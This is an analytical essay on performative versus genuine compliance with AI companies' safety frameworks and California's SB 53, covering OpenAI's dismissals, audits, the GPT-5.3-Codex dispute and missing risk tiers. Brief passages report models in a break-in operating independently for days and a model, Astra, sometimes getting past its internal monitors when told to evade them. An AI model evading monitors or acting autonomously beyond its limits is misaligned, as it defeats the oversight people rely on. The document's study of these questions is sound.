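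NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees that it does not meet the promise, but he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI let them in voluntarily. He also finds it plausible that the programme satisfies the separate White House accord that OpenAI signed in September.

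EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4, Apollo had complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo had secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If it hadn't, readers might have taken an inconclusive report as mild reassurance.

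### What insiders have said

Employees can know things that no document records, such as whether anyone expected a review to matter. But most see only part of the process, and those who speak publicly may be the unhappiest.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team in October 2026, criticized the company's whole approach. Constantin reports that Robinson thinks OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works for more capable models. He wants AI companies to copy nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He was well placed to see how fast and how carefully the company worked, but he did not claim that its leaders were unwilling to change their minds in response to safety findings.

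Reports of unheeded warnings could be stronger evidence, but they often don't specify who received the warning. For example, the Reuters report that OpenAI staff struggled to keep up with test data would be much more useful if it showed that a particular manager had heard about the problem. By contrast, the people who approved OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update knew about the testers' doubts, so reviewers can ask whether they weighed those doubts properly.

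### The three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

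OpenAI said it fired the three researchers because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, but did not disclose the details. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's public statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

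The three dispute this. In a letter published on October 8, they denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to the news site The Information and any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. Korbak said the reason OpenAI gave orally was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Jasmine Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

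A company can have good reasons to limit what staff tell an outside reviewer, and an employee assigned to help the reviewer can break those limits in good faith. Managers can also use such limits to punish candour. Without the evidence behind OpenAI's decision, outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. They also report Balesni's claim that the company objected to "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The three writers help AI whistleblowers speak out, so their article is advocacy. It supports the researchers' case but does not independently confirm why OpenAI dismissed them.

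Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make later reviews less informative. The three wrote that OpenAI's handling of the matter was making current employees afraid to speak. A nervous employee may give an assessor only the safest answer, even if the assessor has every document. The letter also raised the fear that OpenAI would stop working with METR or give auditors much narrower access. OpenAI did not stop working with METR, which was among the assessors it named in November. The fear of narrower access looks more realistic after Apollo's complaint about limits, although there is no evidence that the dismissals led to them.

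The letter was mainly about monitoring and outside scrutiny. It is therefore relevant to whether OpenAI will allow people to discover a sham safety review, but it is not direct evidence that a particular review was a sham.

### Whistleblower protection in California

California's SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", who manage the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must not retaliate against them for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to act.

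The act also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee who sues must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and when deciding whether to do so must consider whether the developer's conduct would frighten other employees into silence.

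Employees outside the safety team also have some protection. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a breach of SB 53 to the authorities. This can help expose performative compliance because SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about whether a large developer followed its framework. An employee with reasonable cause to believe that a company had misled the public about a staged review could report the statement without showing a risk to life.

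Reporting a danger is much harder when nobody has broken the law. Under SB 53, only covered employees can do so, and the danger must meet the act's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. The institute worries that the threshold will discourage people from reporting, since nobody can calculate such a risk precisely. It also objects that the act excludes contractors and outside evaluators, although developers often use both for safety testing. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, a small sum for a large developer, but a successful lawsuit could cost it more.

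Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for the law's narrow eligibility. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, is also critical, but credits the law with requiring developers to provide a secure internal reporting channel and tell employees about their rights. Those duties may help most when managers would act on a problem if they heard about it.

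SB 53's list of people to whom a covered employee can report doesn't include journalists or private evaluators. If Korbak is right that OpenAI objected to conversations with METR, the act might not have protected those conversations. Korbak would have had a stronger claim to protection for raising the same concerns with a manager, provided the concerns revealed a breach of the act. The public may never hear about a protected report, because California keeps employees' reports as confidential as companies' incident reports.

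### When the audit is the ritual

Outside review can itself become a procedure that companies carry out for show. Michael Power made that argument about auditing long before AI companies wrote safety frameworks, and even the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser. The danger is greatest when the standard is undemanding. Suppose a framework requires leaders only to consider a pause after an alarming test. An auditor who finds a note that they discussed it for five minutes would have to report full compliance, and the company could then advertise the auditor's approval.

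This is a serious problem for compliance reviews of frameworks as vague as those Stelling and colleagues graded. It also means a clean audit can do harm, because customers and officials may stop asking about issues the auditor never examined.

Better access reduces the risk. An auditor who sees messages from before a release can check whether leaders discussed the findings, and one who can plant a dangerous model can test whether anyone stops it. But a company can give generous access to its models while excluding its leaders' decisions from the review, as the terms of the Hugging Face inquiry did. Auditors therefore need some freedom to trace a finding to the person who received it.

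The right to publish makes it harder for a company to hide a bad result. It should include the right to describe what the company withheld, so that readers don't mistake a narrow inquiry for a broad one. Payment also matters, because an auditor whose income depends on the company has a reason to be lenient. METR and Redwood took no fee from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry, although OpenAI gave them free use of its model for the analysis.

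Independent standards most directly address the objection that a company's rules may be undemanding, because the company can no longer pass by lowering them. California's November proposals would have the state set baseline standards, and Brundage and colleagues also want a body that audits the auditors, like the one that oversees US accounting firms. Such a body could itself end up checking only paperwork, but it would be more likely to notice a bad auditor if it sometimes repeated an audit and compared the results.

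## The border with ordinary breach

A watchdog or auditor who checks a developer against its own rules will mostly find missed steps, such as a late test or a missing score. Missing a step is a different fault from taking one only for show, although several misses in a row can make the whole safety process look performative. To help tell the two apart, an auditor can ask whether the developer took the required step and whether the result could have changed the decision.

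| | Decision open to the result | Decision closed to the result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer took the step | Genuine compliance | Performative compliance |
| Developer did not take the step | Ordinary breach | Open disregard |

A skipped step has no result, so for the bottom row the second question is whether leaders would have acted on one. A company that forgot a test but would have delayed the launch over a bad score has committed an ordinary breach. If it skipped the test because no score would have changed the launch, and doesn't pretend otherwise, it has openly disregarded its rules. xAI came close to open disregard when it released Grok Code Fast 1 with a score far over its own limit, although it said the limit did not cover coding models.

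The table is only a preliminary classification, because it leaves out the conditions about credit and knowledge. A step that could not influence anything may still be an honest failure, like the scans of the Boeing 787's batteries. The bottom row assumes that the developer does not claim to have taken the step. If it does, it has lied, which is a separate offence.

Distinguishing a sham from an ordinary breach matters because they need different remedies. A developer can repair a breach by taking the step it missed and fixing whatever caused the lapse. In a sham, the developer has already taken the step, so leaders need to change how they make the decision. Calling every lapse a sham would also give developers less reason to report their own lapses.

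### A lapse that Anthropic reported itself

When Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had not fully complied with the previous version. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without standard techniques that might have slightly improved the model's performance. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

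This is a clear case of ordinary breach. Anthropic did the tests, admitted that they were late, and showed no sign of having planned to ignore them. The weaker testing methods were arguably the more serious lapse, because a three-day delay rarely changes a score, but a poor method can make a model look less capable than it is. The disclosure is modest evidence of good faith, since small lapses are easy to admit.

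### A disputed reading: GPT-5.3-Codex

Sometimes people disagree about whether the rule required the step. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold, but could not rule it out.

A High rating triggers several protections under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. One guards against misalignment when the company uses the model heavily inside the company, and is meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without this protection. OpenAI replied that the protection was necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long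 periods), and that the model had not shown such autonomy (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI had made the same argument in the system card, writing that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

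Even on OpenAI's reading, the outcome depended on how autonomous the model was, and the evidence on that was mixed. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It described its cyber test results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's tests, the model often stopped early by giving up or asking for hints, against its instructions.

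OpenAI applied a different burden of proof to each ability. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because OpenAI could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because nobody had demonstrated it. The cautious approach would have required the safeguards in both cases. Without a threshold for autonomy, no test score could have triggered the safeguards automatically. But the decision was still open if OpenAI's experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, would have called for them after seeing stronger evidence. OpenAI says these experts reviewed the question and agreed that the model lacked this autonomy.

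OpenAI broke no rule if its reading is right. Even if it did break one, as critics say, the case looks more like an ordinary breach than a sham, because OpenAI disclosed the disputed reading in the system card on the day the card was published. It also admitted in the card that its internal monitoring checked the model's actions only afterwards and would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. A company staging a review would have had little reason to publish either point.

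The timing still counts against OpenAI. A developer that finds an ambiguity just before a release can amend the rule first or satisfy both readings, and OpenAI did neither. Internal messages from before the release could show whether its staff had always read the rule this way. If they had started preparing the safeguards because they thought the rule required them, and then stopped, the ambiguity would look like an excuse.

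The same safeguards came up again after the Hugging Face break-in in July. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the models involved had reportedly operated independently for days, so OpenAI could no longer argue that its models lacked autonomy, and he asked where the safeguards were (Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). This complaint is stronger than the February one because it holds even on OpenAI's own reading of the rule. OpenAI did have some internal monitoring by then, though METR later found gaps in it, so the question is whether the safeguards were good enough.

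Several experts also told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development. OpenAI did not directly say whether they had, but said it was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report. Johnston thought a plain reading supported the experts, but conceded that the wording left room for dispute. The threshold refers to attacks using previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in the break-in were severe enough. Vague thresholds make it hard to prove either a breach or compliance.

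### Risk tiers that did not appear

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its official framework under California's SB 53. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and describes three tiers of increasing danger for most of them.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI then released three models without assigning them any tiers: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no mention of the tiers in any of the three system cards. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

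In the framework, OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". This is weaker than the commitment Forlini describes, which is to give every new model a tier in each category. OpenAI set no tiers for harmful manipulation and called most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It promised to publish details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting", but did not expressly promise to publish a tier for each model.

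The omission matters little for cyberattacks. Tier 2 is defined much like High in the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 3 much like Critical, so anyone who read that Astra had reached Critical could work out that it belonged in Tier 3.

The Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control. A model in Tier 2 can reliably evade detection across a range of tests, including by hiding its intentions from monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had reported that Astra sometimes got past its internal monitors when told to evade them. If OpenAI had published a tier, it would have had to decide whether "sometimes" amounts to "reliably" and defend that decision.

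SB 53 provides a better argument against OpenAI than the framework does. The act requires a large developer to publish, with each new model, summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it did under its framework and of their results. These risks include a model escaping its developer's control. If OpenAI assessed Astra for this risk under its framework, it had to publish a summary. If it did not assess Astra for this risk, it probably broke the framework, unless it can show that an assessment was not appropriate or practicable.

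OpenAI could answer that it published the summary under other headings. Astra's system card discusses deception, sabotage and how hard the model is to monitor, all of which bear on loss of control. A court might accept that, since the act does not require the word "tier". OpenAI's public reply did not make this argument. It emphasized the Preparedness Framework, which does not help because the framework reportedly leaves out loss of control.

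The missing tiers are weak evidence of a staged review. OpenAI may have assigned them privately, or its staff may have kept using the system-card template they had before May. If nobody at OpenAI used the tiers, the company published a procedure that did not govern its daily work, which organisation theorists call decoupling. It would have gained legal credit for rules it was not using, but it would not have pretended to apply them to a particular model.

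### Rules that Anthropic loosened or wrote thin

A developer can avoid breaking a strict rule by changing it first. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Karnofsky and Kaplan defended the change by citing competition and the pressure the old rule put on the company's judgements.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had written that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices as models grew more capable or competition intensified. Anthropic made the February change openly, publishing the new policy, and its leaders gave reasons for it. The law does little about a commitment that a company openly abandons.

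By Anthropic's account of its two documents, SB 53 would not have applied to the pause commitment in any case. The commitment was in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, not in the Frontier Compliance Framework that the company wrote to meet the law. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It also sets out tiers for assessing models and explains Anthropic's approach to safeguards.

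Gallagher objects that the legal document is much thinner, because it defines tiers of risk but ties no binding safeguards to them. The state can enforce this document, but it leaves most choices to the company, and the detailed promises are in a policy the state cannot enforce as a framework. She argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic fully compliant with the legal document, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass.

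Anthropic says it keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal framework so that the policy can go beyond the law, or differ from it, as the technology changes. There is a reasonable case for this, because if any promise in a legal framework can lead to a penalty, a company with a single document has a strong reason to remove its most ambitious promises. Gallagher also reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball considers SB 53's lack of detailed instructions arguably a strength, because the technology is moving too fast for officials to write the best standards.

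The drawback is that the public may give the company credit for both documents as if both were binding. OpenAI has adopted a similar split, and its legal framework also lacks a list of safeguards for each tier. According to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, California's remaining choices in carrying out the law include how detailed these frameworks should be.

Neither of Anthropic's decisions is performative compliance. A company that replaces a rule before it applies has neither skipped a required step nor pretended to carry one out. Writing a thin framework is closer to creative compliance, because the company meets the requirement to have rules while leaving itself free to do as it likes. The judgement would change if Anthropic's leaders had privately decided, well before February, that they would never pause, but kept citing the commitment as a safeguard. There is no public evidence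 of this. The best evidence would be the dates of internal discussions, because Karnofsky's account shows that leaders worried about the downsides of a pause but doesn't show when they ruled one out.

### From repeated breach to sham

To prove that a developer's compliance was a sham, critics must show that the developer missed a required step, knew it had, still claimed to have complied, and kept the benefit of that claim. Critics who list several breaches often suggest that together they prove a sham, but none of the cases clearly meets all four conditions.

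| Case | Missed a required step? | Knew it? | Still claimed compliance? | Kept the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's late evaluations | Yes | Yes, by the time it disclosed them | No, it admitted the lapse | Little benefit to keep |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed | Knew its wording could suggest so | Yes | Yes, the release went ahead |
| OpenAI's missing tiers | Unclear | No public evidence | Yes | Yes, all three releases went ahead |
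| Anthropic's policy change | No, it changed the rule | Does not apply | No, it announced the change | Yes, it avoided a possible pause |

The GPT-5.3-Codex case comes closest. Its weak point is the premise that the rule required the safeguards, because if it didn't, there was no breach for OpenAI to know about. The premise that OpenAI knew of a breach is also uncertain, since OpenAI could have known that others might read the rule strictly without believing they were right. The case of the missing tiers is weaker, because it is not clear that OpenAI had to publish them or that anyone there noticed they were missing.

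A case that satisfied all four premises would show that the developer knowingly made a false claim about a step it had missed, which is closer to fraud than to performative compliance. To show performative compliance, the argument also needs the premise that the missing result could not have changed the decision. A company that hid a skipped test out of embarrassment might still have acted on a bad score if it had run the test.

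Repeated breaches can help to establish that further premise, but counting them is a poor way to do it. Three system cards that use the same template may omit the tiers for the same reason, so they count as roughly one lapse. A breach after a clear warning is stronger evidence. The September complaint put OpenAI on notice about the tiers, so omitting them from later releases without explanation would be harder to explain as a mistake.

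A company that is protecting its launches will tend to miss the steps whose results could delay them, while a disorganised company will miss convenient and inconvenient steps alike. By this test, OpenAI's omission of the tiers looks more like disorganisation or a narrow reading of the rules. OpenAI left out the cyber tier as well as the loss-of-control tier, and it had nothing to gain by hiding the cyber tier because it had already told the public that Astra was at the top of its scale for cyber risk.

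### Breach, misstatement and good faith in SB 53

Under California's SB 53, breaking a framework and misleading people about it are separate violations. The ban on misleading statements covers statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether the developer complies with its framework. A developer that skips a promised test has broken its framework. It may also have broken the ban if it claims to have followed the framework, but not if it discloses that it skipped the test.

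Under the act, good faith is a defence for statements but not for failing to follow the framework. The statement must also have been reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim can still break the law. If a developer failed to follow the framework through a sincere mistake, a court might consider the violation less severe and impose a smaller penalty, but it would still be a violation. Lawmakers added the exception for statements late in the process, when they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly.

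The difference matters in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. If a court accepted that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework in February 2026 and that it required the missing safeguards, OpenAI would have broken it even if its staff sincerely believed they had complied. OpenAI's statement that it had complied might still be lawful if that belief was reasonable. The note in the system card would help OpenAI show sincerity, but critics could also use it to argue that the company knew its own rule called for the safeguards.

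This argument has been harder to make since May, because OpenAI's newer document is now its framework under SB 53. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may no longer count as breaking the SB 53 framework. A misleading statement about that promise could still be unlawful, because the act covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they concern.

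The act also gives a developer 30 days after changing its rules to publish and justify the change. Read literally, this lets a developer loosen a rule on launch day, release the model, and explain the change a month later. A court might hold the developer to the published version until then, but the act does not expressly require this.

### When a sham breaks neither rule

A developer can stage a review for show and still do everything its framework requires. Suppose the framework requires leaders to consider a risk report before each release. If they privately agree that nothing in the report will stop the launch and then read it in a meeting, they have formally considered it and can truthfully say they followed the procedure.

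A stricter promise is of limited help. OpenAI states that if a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, it will not deploy the model without further safeguards. A developer that does not intend to keep such a promise breaks it only if a model exceeds the limit. There is no breach if every model stays below the limit, or if the developer decides what risk is acceptable and always finds the risk acceptable. Whether there is a breach in law depends on what the developer did, while the charge of performative compliance depends on what it would have done if the result had been different.

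The rule on misleading statements can cover more cases, because a true statement can still mislead. A company with a sham process can fairly safely say, "We completed our review." Saying "We released this model because our review found it safe" is riskier, since it implies that the finding affected the decision. If the chief executive knew that the finding could not affect the decision, the good-faith exception would not apply. Whether a sham is unlawful under SB 53 may therefore depend on how specific the company's claims about it are. A cautious legal department could remove the specific claims without fixing the process.

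General consumer law fills part of this gap. SB 53 expressly leaves other legal remedies in place, so the state can also use California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that are likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to prove an intent to deceive, so it avoids one of the hardest parts of the case, showing what a particular executive knew. The Unfair Competition Law could also apply to advertising and interviews that never mention a safety framework.

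But to prove deception, the state would still have to show that the review could not affect the release. It would need the same internal evidence as any other investigator, though it can subpoena that evidence. The company could also argue that a general remark about taking safety seriously is too vague to mislead anyone. Consumer law is therefore better suited to false claims about particular safeguards, which is closer to what California alleges in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), the suit accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, which is an allegation of missing protection rather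 than a staged review.

### Enforcement by early December 2026

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026, eleven months after the act took effect. Only the attorney general can seek one, so the Midas Project cannot sue under the act over GPT-5.3-Codex or the missing tiers. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

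California became more active after the summer's incidents. The California Attorney General's Office announced its subpoena to OpenAI in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). That is not an accusation against either company, and his November lawsuit named only OpenAI.

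Bonta has also sought stronger powers, introducing a bill with a state senator to slow AI development and manage its risks better. The bill includes "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). No court has yet decided how much freedom a developer has to interpret its own framework, so OpenAI and its critics can each maintain that their reading is correct.
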